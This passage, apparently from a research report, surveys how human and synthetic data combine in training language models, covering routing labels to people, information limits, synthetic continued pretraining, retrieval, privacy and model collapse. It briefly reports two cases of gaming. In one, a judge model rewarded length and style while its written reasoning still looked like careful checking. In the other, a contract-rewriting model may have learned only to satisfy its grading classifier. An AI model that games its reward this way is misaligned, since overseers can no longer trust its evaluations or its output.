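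The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons after mixed training, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. Every mixture had at least 9,500 of the 10,000 human examples that the full budget would buy, so a lack of human data can't explain this. Like Lee and colleagues' test, the result counts against Fitzpatrick's claim that the two kinds of data work best together, at least when a developer simply pools them.

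Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the AI judge's bias. They use the human labels to measure that bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge prefers the longer of two clauses in 60% of 10,000 pairs. Lawyers label a random 400 of those pairs and prefer the longer clause in 48%, while the judge prefers it in 61% of the same 400. The judge's estimated bias is 13 points, so the corrected figure for the full set is 47%. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training penalty in direct preference optimisation.

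The first test of the method reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets at random, then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, the corrected method won 78.8% of comparisons, against 65.0% for pooling and 80.4% for training on all the true labels. However, random reversals are noise, and the method is meant to correct bias. In a more realistic dialogue test, a small model provided the weak labels and a larger one provided labels in place of people. The corrected method won 79.1% of comparisons, against 72.3% for pooling and 83.7% for full labelling. Neither test compared real human labels with a real judge's errors.

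### Sending selected comparisons to people

Another way to combine the sources is routing, in which a judge model labels most comparisons and people label those it is most likely to get wrong. Miranda and colleagues developed an influential version in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025). Their method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different divisions of the work between people and a judge, then uses those predictions to choose a division (as explained in Ding, Gao and colleagues, *Who Should We Listen to More?*, 2026). Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several answers, but left open whether the gains carry over to training a language model.

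Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label every pair of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores conflicted with GPT-4o's label, a sign that the label might be wrong. They automatically reversed the labels with the strongest conflict and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then trained a new reward model, counting each human label several times and leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs. After several rounds, they used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

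People labelled only 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

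The random and selected rows use the same number of human labels, so the benefit came from the selection method and the accompanying cleaning. Repeated rounds of the procedure without any human labels left the reward model about as accurate as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it removed noisy labels.

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, human labels for 10,000 pairs cost $13,000. Having a model judge label every pair and sending only 6% of the pairs to people would cost about $880. With lawyers at $50 a label, the same approach would cut the cost from $500,000 to about $30,000.

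One of Xu and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with other findings about the same data, though. Their reward model's accuracy on held-out dialogue labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, but Banerjee and colleagues cite only 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness data. At that rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match one person's labels only about 75% of the time. The labels in Xu and colleagues' test must have been much more consistent. Routing may therefore save less where specialists often disagree.

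Ding and colleagues choose comparisons in a different way. The model in training predicts which answer a given user would prefer, and three stronger models make the same prediction. If the model gives answer A a probability p and the stronger models give it an average probability m, the expected error is

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

Suppose the model is 90% sure that a user prefers A, while the stronger models put the chance at 30%. The expected error is 0.57, so the comparison is a good candidate for a human label. If the stronger models also put the chance at 90%, the expected error falls to 0.09. If the model is at 50%, the expected error is 0.25 regardless of the stronger models' estimate. The method therefore prioritizes comparisons where the model is probably confident but wrong, which a router based on the model's own uncertainty would miss.

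With true labels for 20% of comparisons, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. Selecting comparisons by the model's uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%. The users and their "true" preferences were synthetic, so the experiment shows how well the selection works but not how real people would answer.

Studies with real raters also find gains from combining human and AI labels, although they measure label accuracy, not the accuracy of a model trained on the labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On items where the AI had low confidence, its accuracy was 60.5% and people's was 71.3%. Sending those items to people made the combined labels more accurate than the AI's alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found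 a similar benefit on low-confidence items, even though the AI beat people by an average of 19 points across all tasks.

A router can also decide how many people label an item. For *CropReward* (2026), a dataset about cropping photographs, five AI judges voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people labelled a pair if the judges were unanimous, and up to six did if the judges were split. People supplied every final label, so this design saved less money but did not rely on the judges being right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human labels to guide the AI labellers.

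As AI judges improve, it becomes harder to route questions to a person only when that person would help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared routing methods on eight datasets and found that many useful human corrections went unused. One method, based on the content of each question, caught 191 corrections that a method based on the consistency of Claude Sonnet's answers missed, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong human ones. With Google's Gemini, one consistency-based router sent every question to the AI and another sent 98%.

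This is a particular problem for a firm with private rules. Routers generally look for signs of doubt, such as low confidence or disagreement between models. No model has been given the dairy company's rule about naming a court, so all of them may prefer the same wrong draft with high confidence, and the router would not send it to a lawyer. A random sample of pairs would eventually expose the error, because lawyers would also check cases where the models agree. Xu and colleagues' results show that random checks are an inefficient way to correct individual labels, but Xia and colleagues' method needs a representative sample to measure a judge's bias. Such a firm would have to split its lawyers' time between doubtful pairs and pairs chosen at random.

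## What synthetic data can add, and what private documents supply

A lawyer's spot check is useful because the lawyer knows the firm's rule and the judge model doesn't. Information theory makes this difference precise and sets a limit on what any model can put into synthetic data.

### The information limit

Suppose a law firm wants a model to draft indemnity clauses the way the firm does. In these clauses, a seller promises to cover some of a buyer's losses. The firm caps the seller's liability at the full purchase price instead of half, leaves tax claims outside the cap, and gives the buyer 30 days to report a claim instead of 60. A model trained on public contracts assigns equal probability to each of these choices and its alternative. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, so identifying the firm's takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits of information.

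Call the firm's combination Z. Let M be the generator, C the material in its prompt and S the synthetic data it writes. The mutual information I(Z;S) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Z that seeing S removes, on average. The limit is

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;M,C)

Synthetic data can't contain more information about the firm's choices than the generator and its prompt already do. If they contain nothing about those choices, the limit is zero bits, even for a million synthetic clauses. If the prompt includes a drafting manual that covers the cap and the tax exception but not the notice period, the limit is two bits.

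This follows from the data processing inequality, because the generator's output depends on Z only through M and C. The random draws that vary the output's wording are unrelated to the firm, so they add variety but no information about the firm's choices.

The limit holds only if nothing else that depends on Z selects or edits the synthetic data. Suppose a partner deletes every clause with the wrong notice period. The remaining clauses then reveal the period, although no prompt contained it. If V stands for the partner's decisions, the limit becomes

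I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;M,C) + I(Z;V | M,C)

The last term is the information that V gives about Z beyond what M and C already contain. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use a similar formula to explain why some synthetic data improves a model and some damages it. They call a training loop "information-closed" if it only recycles the model's own output, and "information-open" if an outside signal shapes the data. Their examples include software tests, fixed scoring criteria and judge models that don't change during training.

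A loop can be open for one purpose and closed for another. A fixed judge model may contain a lot of information about clear drafting but none about the 30-day notice period, so its choices can help the firm's model write better clauses but can't teach it the notice period. People can also open a loop without meaning to. A partner who reads two synthetic datasets and picks the better one adds up to one bit of information, even if the firm describes the process as fully automatic.

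### Why the limit leaves room for improvement

The limit depends on what the generator knows, so distillation from a stronger teacher can still add information that the student model lacks.

The limit also doesn't account for how hard it is to work out what the documents imply. Suppose the firm's manual puts the cap on page 12 and the tax exception on page 40, and a buyer brings a $9 million tax claim after an $8 million purchase. The manual contains everything needed to decide whether the cap applies, but a small model may fail to connect the two pages. A synthetic example that works through the case can teach the model to apply the firm's rules, even though it adds no information about them.

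*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from German law that this works. A language model read sections of Germany's main legal codes and wrote questions and answers at four levels of difficulty. Under one section, for example, a dead person's possession of things passes to the heir. The easiest question asks what happens to possession after a death. The second asks the same thing as a client would, without citing the section, and the third describes a dispute over valuables taken from a dead tenant's flat. The hardest questions combine several sections. A reviewer model then discarded unsupported and repetitive pairs, keeping 23,905 of 31,777.

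Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, answered 36.8% of open questions on the civil code correctly before training on this synthetic data and 76.4% afterwards, as judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, scored 74.7%. The test questions came from sections that had supplied no training examples, so Gemma probably became better at using what it already knew. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, since Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same code rose only from 67.0% to 75.1%.

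The generation method mattered a great deal. Training on data from a simpler prompt with no reviewer lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 on questions about miscellaneous legal documents from 43.0% to 35.4%, while training on the graded questions raised it to 55.4%. Bashir and colleagues changed the prompts and added the reviewer at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

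*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that synthetic records made from an analyst's own data add nothing to a standard statistical estimate. Suppose the firm wants to know how often buyers accept its liability cap and has records of 40 negotiations. If it generates 4,000 more from them, it still has evidence from only 40. An analyst who counted the synthetic records as real would report a margin of error about a tenth of the correct size. The proof doesn't cover prediction, which is closer to what a language model does.

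### How much one judgement can carry

If neither the generator nor its prompt contains the firm's choices, a lawyer could supply them by comparing drafts. A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. It carries the full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand and the label is certain to be right. If the label is right with probability q and its errors are random, the comparison carries

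1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

For q = 0.75, this is 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or about 0.19 bits. At q = 0.5 it is zero, so extra votes from a judge model with no information about the firm's rules can't reveal them.

At 0.19 bits per comparison, the firm needs at least 16 comparisons to convey its three choices. A simple method is to have lawyers vote nine times on each choice, which takes 27 votes. If each vote has an independent 75% chance of being right, the majority is right about 95% of the time on each choice. Each pair of drafts must also differ only in the choice being voted on. Two drafts with the same cap provide no information about the cap, and if two drafts differ in both the cap and the notice period, the label doesn't show which difference decided it.

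A lawyer could write down all three choices in one sentence, so comparisons are an inefficient way to communicate a rule that somebody can state. They make more sense when lawyers can recognise a better draft but can't explain why it's better.

### Verifiable rewards

A computer program can sometimes supply the outside judgement. In training with verifiable rewards, a developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, and the model writes several solutions. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a simple version of the method, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's own:

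advantage = reward − average reward

Suppose two of eight solutions pass. The average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

The information in each check depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. If the model has an even chance of passing, a result carries one bit. If it passes once in 100 attempts, the average result carries about 0.08 bits. Developers therefore get the most information from problems that the model solves some of the time.

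Li and colleagues argue that models often learn more efficiently from such checks than from ideal answers. Suppose a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions. A model that learns to reproduce one of them has to learn ten bits of information that identify that solution but have nothing to do with correctness. A pass-or-fail check rewards all 1,024 equally. The argument suits mathematics better than law, because a firm may care which of 1,024 legally equivalent clauses its lawyers send out, and would then want the model to learn some of those ten bits.

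A check can improve a model without revealing the right answer. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied this in linear regression, a much simpler setting than a language model. Their model generated answers from its own imperfect estimates, and a perfect verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the truth. Training on the accepted answers could reduce the model's error. But when training updated only some of the model's parameters, making the verifier stricter eventually increased the error because too few examples passed. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found, also in linear regression, that repeated training with a biased verifier moves the model toward the verifier's errors.

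Mathematics now has checks powerful enough for research problems. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, a space that can be deformed continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

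Even with a proof checker, people may still plan the work and guide the AI. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project to write a proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture in Lean. Mathematicians planned the proof with explicit milestones, and AI agents worked on the parts in parallel. The milestones also let the mathematicians see where the agents were stuck and guide them.

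Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. A program can check that an indemnity clause states the agreed cap, uses defined terms and refers to sections that exist, but not whether the clause protects the client, whether the buyer will accept it or whether a court would enforce it. Many clauses never reach a court, and a dispute may arise years after drafting. Its outcome also depends on the facts of the dispute, so it is weak evidence about the drafting. Li and colleagues consider the shortage of reliable checks the main obstacle to extending synthetic data beyond fields such as mathematics and code.

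A developer can train a judge model as a substitute for human feedback, but it may learn to rely on the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained one on correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct solutions came from one family of models, which was wordy, and all the incorrect ones came from another, which was terse. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. The problem disappeared once the team balanced the sources. A law firm could easily make the same mistake if its good examples came from partners and its bad ones from trainees.

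### Turning private documents into training data

The law firm in Fitzpatrick's example can put its private documents into C. If the drafting manual contains all three choices about indemnity clauses, the information limit rises from zero to three bits, and a model can write the training examples.

The obvious alternative is to train directly on the manual, but this works badly. A model may need to see a fact expressed in hundreds or thousands of different ways before it learns it reliably, and a manual may give each rule once. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, developed a method called EntiGraph to supply the missing variety. It has four steps:

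1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, meaning the people, places and concepts in it. For the firm's manual, these might include "liability cap", "purchase price" and "tax claim".
2. The model takes two or three entities at a time and writes a passage about how they relate to one another in that document. Twenty entities yield 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.
3. The developer collects the passages from all the documents into one synthetic dataset.
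4. A second model trains on this dataset by predicting each next word, as in its original training. The developer mixes in some general text to limit forgetting.

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens in total. GPT-4 Turbo turned them into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as much. Training on this text raised the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the source texts, which it answered without access to those texts. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%.

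Training on the original texts alone left Llama slightly worse than no training at all. Training on paraphrases of them helped, but accuracy rose more slowly with the amount of text than it did with EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues say EntiGraph does better because it "rearranges" knowledge. If one page of a manual links the liability cap to the purchase price and another links tax claims to the cap, a synthetic passage can connect all three. In their mathematical model, the gains have a ceiling because the method can add only connections that follow from the documents, so even 455 million synthetic tokens would not supply a notice period that the manual omits.

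*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later simplified the method by replacing the search for entities with seven fixed prompts, such as a request for a case study or a teacher's explanation. On the same texts and with the same amount of synthetic data, it reached 57.0%, using a generator that cost about one-fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence that the new information came from the documents rather than from a more capable generator. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own training data from 200 Wikipedia passages. After training, its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3% when it could not see them. Before this training, the model scored 91.4% when it could read the passages. The training used 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages, and many of the answers were short phrases taken from the text. Questions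 about how several contract rules interact would probably be harder.

### Retrieval as an alternative

A firm can also leave the model unchanged and give it the relevant documents when someone asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, usually called retrieval, a search system finds passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. When a lawyer asks for an indemnity clause, the system finds the relevant page of the manual and the model uses it to draft the clause. Retrieval requires no synthetic training data, and the firm can change a rule by replacing a page.

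Retrieval raised Llama's accuracy to 60.4% in Yang and colleagues' test, so EntiGraph alone gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Using both raised accuracy to 62.6%.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the performance of EntiGraph and three other methods levelled off below that of retrieval, even with more data and a larger generator. The researchers got better results by combining synthetic documents with synthetic questions and explained answers. They also told the generator to focus each document on a particular question, which increased the range of topics. They tested this on the same articles and books, on long medical documents and on company financial documents.

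| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Synthetic training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 60.4% | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| Articles and books (Han and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Articles and books (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medicine (Han and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
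| Medicine (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Finance (Han and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Finance (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training on synthetic data beat retrieval in five of Han and colleagues' six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The finance test had only 150 questions, so Qwen's gain there from adding training to retrieval is about two questions. The medical results are more persuasive because adding training to retrieval raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points.

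The synthetic documents seem to teach the model facts, and the synthetic questions seem to teach it how to recall those facts and reason from them. Han and colleagues trained a model on documents about the articles and books together with questions from the unrelated medical collection. It did better on the articles and books than with the documents alone, though questions about those same texts helped more.

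The trained models in these experiments were all small. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts and 86.1% with the relevant text in its prompt, far above the small model with both training and retrieval. A law firm that can use a leading model should therefore first try giving it the manual. Training has a clearer advantage when the firm must run a small model on its own computers, or when a task draws on more documents than a search can reliably find.

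### A test on one company's contracts

The closest published test of the law firm example comes from Con Edison, a New York utility. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews changes suppliers propose to the company's contracts. The system flags changes the company would probably reject and rewrites them. Indemnification was among the clauses with the most unacceptable changes.

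The team began with 24 model revisions and 20 contracts that the company had already negotiated. The team inferred labels from the tracked edits in the contracts. A provision counted as unacceptable if somebody had edited it, and as acceptable if it differed from the company's template but nobody had edited it. This produced 430 labelled revisions, 287 of them acceptable.

A language model used a few of these as examples to write new acceptable and unacceptable revisions. A filter compared each new revision with the most similar real ones and discarded it if most of them had the opposite label, which left about 27,000 synthetic revisions. A classifier trained only on synthetic revisions correctly labelled 84.7% of the 430 real ones. Llama, prompted with similar examples but not trained for the task, got 65.7% right, slightly below the 66.7% that a program would have scored by calling everything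 acceptable.

The 84.7% figure probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new contracts, because the 430 revisions also served as examples for the generator and as the standard for the filter. The evidence on rewriting is even weaker. The classifier rated 81.9% of the system's rewrites acceptable after reinforcement learning, up from 67.5% before. But it also supplied the training reward, so the model may just have learned to produce rewrites that the classifier accepts.

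The experiment shows how human judgement can enter training without anyone labelling data for that purpose. Con Edison's staff had already expressed their views by editing contracts, and the generator turned a few hundred of those decisions into thousands of examples. The synthetic revisions still missed details that the labels didn't explain. The system struggled with changes to budgets and dates, and it had no information about which supplier had proposed a change, which matters because wording that suits one supplier may not suit another. The filter may have made the difficulty with budgets and dates worse. Two indemnity clauses that differ only in the size of the cap look very similar, so the filter could discard a correct label because the neighbouring clauses had the opposite one.

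### Confidentiality, leaks and copied errors

Confidentiality limits which generator a firm can use. Con Edison's contracts were too sensitive to send to an outside provider, so Topollai and colleagues used two graphics cards in private machines, which could run either an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's output scored 0.31 and the compressed model's scored 0.46 on a measure where lower scores mean closer to the real revisions. With more examples in the prompt, the smaller model reached 0.14. For comparison, two samples of real revisions scored 0.08 against each other.

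A small generator may be good enough for some purposes. Han and colleagues found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one hardly changed the value of synthetic questions, though it improved synthetic documents. Tang and colleagues got their best result on Wikipedia passages from a model that wrote its own data.

Even when everything runs locally, the trained model can reveal what it learned. If the generator is given a client's contract, its synthetic passages may repeat the client's name, the price or an unusual term that identifies the deal. The trained model could then reproduce these details for another client's lawyers. Removing names helps, but a rare combination of terms can still identify a client. Methods like EntiGraph increase this risk because they restate each detail many times so that the model retains it.

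Differential privacy limits this kind of leak mathematically. Let D be the firm's archive and D′ the same archive with one client's file changed. A generator is differentially private if, for every possible synthetic dataset S,

P(S from D) ≤ e^ε × P(S from D′)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular client accepted an unlimited indemnity. With ε = 1, the synthetic data can raise that estimate to at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The data therefore carries at most about 0.16 bits of information about the fact, slightly less than one comparison whose label is right 75% of the time. To train a generator with this protection, developers usually limit how much any one file can change the model at each step, then add random noise to the change.

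The noise reduces accuracy, and the effect is easiest to calculate for a simple count. Suppose the firm wants to release the number of its 400 client files that cap liability at the purchase price. A standard method for ε = 1 typically adds noise of about 1.4 files. If the true number is 300, the noise changes the percentage by about a third of a percentage point. But if only two files contain a clause for nuclear suppliers, the noise is nearly as large as the count. Generating text takes many noisy steps, so the firm has to add more noise at each step to keep the same overall protection.

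Differential privacy preserves common patterns much better than rare ones. This helps the law firm, which wants the model to learn habits that appear in hundreds of files but not one client's secrets. But the method also removes rare clauses that the firm may want the model to know. The firm also has to group all of a client's documents together, because the privacy guarantee weakens when the same secret appears in several files that the method treats as separate.

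Synthetic data handles rare cases poorly even without added noise. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) explains that a synthetic population in official statistics can leave out small groups and the messy errors of real records. It proposes also testing methods on real records, under controlled access. A law firm could likewise test its model on real client files inside a secure system.

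Mistakes in the documents are harder to catch. Suppose an old page of the manual still gives buyers 60 days to report a claim. EntiGraph might restate this in hundreds of passages, each faithful to the page. A reviewer model that sees only the source text, like the one in Bashir and colleagues' system, would approve them all. Con Edison's inferred labels could also be wrong, because a lawyer may edit an acceptable clause for reasons unrelated to its wording. With retrieval, the firm can correct the 60-day rule by replacing the page, but a model that has learned the rule from hundreds of passages needs further training.

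### What survives of the argument from private knowledge

Fitzpatrick is right that a general model can't produce a firm's private rules, however much synthetic data it generates. But where the firm's documents state the rules clearly, developers need those documents more than lawyers' labels. The owner of the documents may keep a strong bargaining position even if it employs nobody to train the model.

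The case for human feedback is stronger where the documents are wrong, out of date or in conflict. If the manual gives buyers 60 days and recent contracts give them 30, a model can find the conflict and guess that the newer figure is right. But it can't confirm the guess if the partners changed the rule in a meeting and nobody recorded it. A partner can settle the question in one sentence. Knowledge that appears in no document is a more serious obstacle, because the firm has nothing to put in the prompt and its lawyers may be unable to state the rule.

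## Model collapse and the conditions that prevent it

A firm that runs out of documents could train its next model on text from the current one, then repeat the process. The usual warning against this is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose accuracy or variety. How strongly this supports keeping people involved depends on what happens to the original data, how many rounds of training there are and whether anything checks the output.

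### How repeated sampling narrows a model

The mechanism is easier to follow with numbers than with text. Suppose the sizes of one kind of insurance claim follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², which measures their spread. An analyst fits a curve to n real claims, draws n synthetic claims from it, fits a new curve to the synthetic claims alone, and repeats.

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the observed claims most probable. For a Gaussian, this sets the variance to the average squared distance between each claim and the sample mean x̄:

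fitted variance = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Squared distances from μ would average σ². But x̄ comes from the same claims and sits closer to them than μ does, which lowers the average by σ²/n. The expected fitted variance is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ². Each later round loses the same fraction of what remains, so after t rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 99% is left.

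The mean also drifts. Each round moves it by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the variances of these moves add up to 63% of σ², which equals the variance the curve has lost. The mean is then typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from its true value.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in each round's variance estimate, but it doesn't stop the collapse. The variance still changes each round by a random factor that averages 1, and multiplying by many such factors tends to shrink it. For instance, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance goes to zero even with this correction, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows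 without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because extreme values are lost.

### Why rare cases disappear first

A similar process removes rare content from text, although text has no single variance. Suppose a model writes 1,000 contracts, and the next model reproduces each kind of clause exactly as often as it appears in them. A clause that belongs in 1 contract in 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in none of them. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one will write it.

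| How common the clause is | Chance of loss after one round | Chance of loss after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 contract in 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 1 contract in 100 | less than 0.01% | about 4% |
| 1 contract in 10 | practically zero | practically zero |

If the process continues forever, only one kind of clause survives. Shumailov and colleagues show that each kind's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. A real language model is less extreme because it gives some probability even to wording missing from its latest training data, but it may still write a rare clause much less often than it should.

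Rare cases in a specialist field matter out of proportion to their frequency. A law firm may have one nuclear supplier among its 200 clients, but a bad clause in that client's contract could cost more than small faults in 100 routine contracts. An average test score would hardly reveal the problem, because if 1 test question in 200 concerns nuclear suppliers, a model that gets all of them wrong loses at most half a percentage point. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's error on all real data from its error on rare data.

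### The experiment behind the warning

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model in a July 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for later models. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

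The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. When later rounds used no original text, the paper reports that performance fell by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from the plot in a 2023 version of the work that perplexity eventually reached a level 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

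Later models generated more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

The result was important in 2024, but it is weak evidence about current practice. The experiments used OPT-125m, which has about one sixty-fourth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter models that firms now fine-tune. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which favors the most probable continuations and leaves out unusual ones. Most importantly, in the main experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. The mathematical results also assume this replacement, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov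 and colleagues, 2025) corrected the notation for it.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

A firm that generates synthetic contracts has no obvious reason to delete its real ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either that dataset alone or the original stories plus all the synthetic data generated so far.

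Error on held-out stories rose from round to round under replacement, but under accumulation it stayed level or fell for every model size the researchers tried. The larger pool explains only part of the difference. When the researchers used purely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Under replacement, error also rose faster when sampling was less random, which supports the concern about beam search.

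For linear regression, they worked out why accumulation helps. Let E be the error of the first model, which learns from real data. Under replacement, every round adds fresh noise of the same size, so the error after t rounds is t × E. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive. Their noise therefore moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error:

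error after t rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A purely synthetic dataset that grows each round falls in between, because its error follows 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Error relative to the first model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round's data replace the last | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
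| Data accumulate | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data also helps in the Gaussian example. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Kazdan and colleagues that, if data accumulate, the expected variance levels off at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, which is 98% for n = 100.

In a test on pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error still rose slowly even with accumulation, and that the generated faces kept broad features but lost details such as glasses. This kind of loss would worry a specialist firm.

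GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. They stabilised the language models because they stayed fixed, and they did not need to be written by people to have this effect.

### Two objections to accumulation

Bounded error is a modest standard. Developers collect more data because they expect their models to keep improving, and Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even a small synthetic share can prevent this. They study a single round of training on a mixture, not a loop. For a linear model with d features and n examples, the error is approximately

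error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how much the rule that generated the synthetic labels differs from the true rule. More data reduces the first term but not the second. A judge model's bias had the same effect in the crossover calculation for human and synthetic labels.

The paper's best-known claim is that 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. Under the paper's formula, if σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100, the noise term with 10,000 examples is 0.01, and a 1% synthetic share adds 0.0001, which raises the error by only 1%. A 1% share would double the error only at a million examples, but a 10% share doubles it at 10,000. A firm with a few thousand examples therefore has little reason to worry about a trace of synthetic data, but good reason to care about its quality once it makes up much of the dataset.

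Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, using a 124-million-parameter model to write the synthetic ones. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the dataset grew. The researchers expected improvement to plateau eventually, based on the theory rather than these experiments. The theory treats real data as correct by definition. If a firm's records are full of errors and its teacher model is accurate, a large difference between the records and the teacher's output isn't a fault in the synthetic data.

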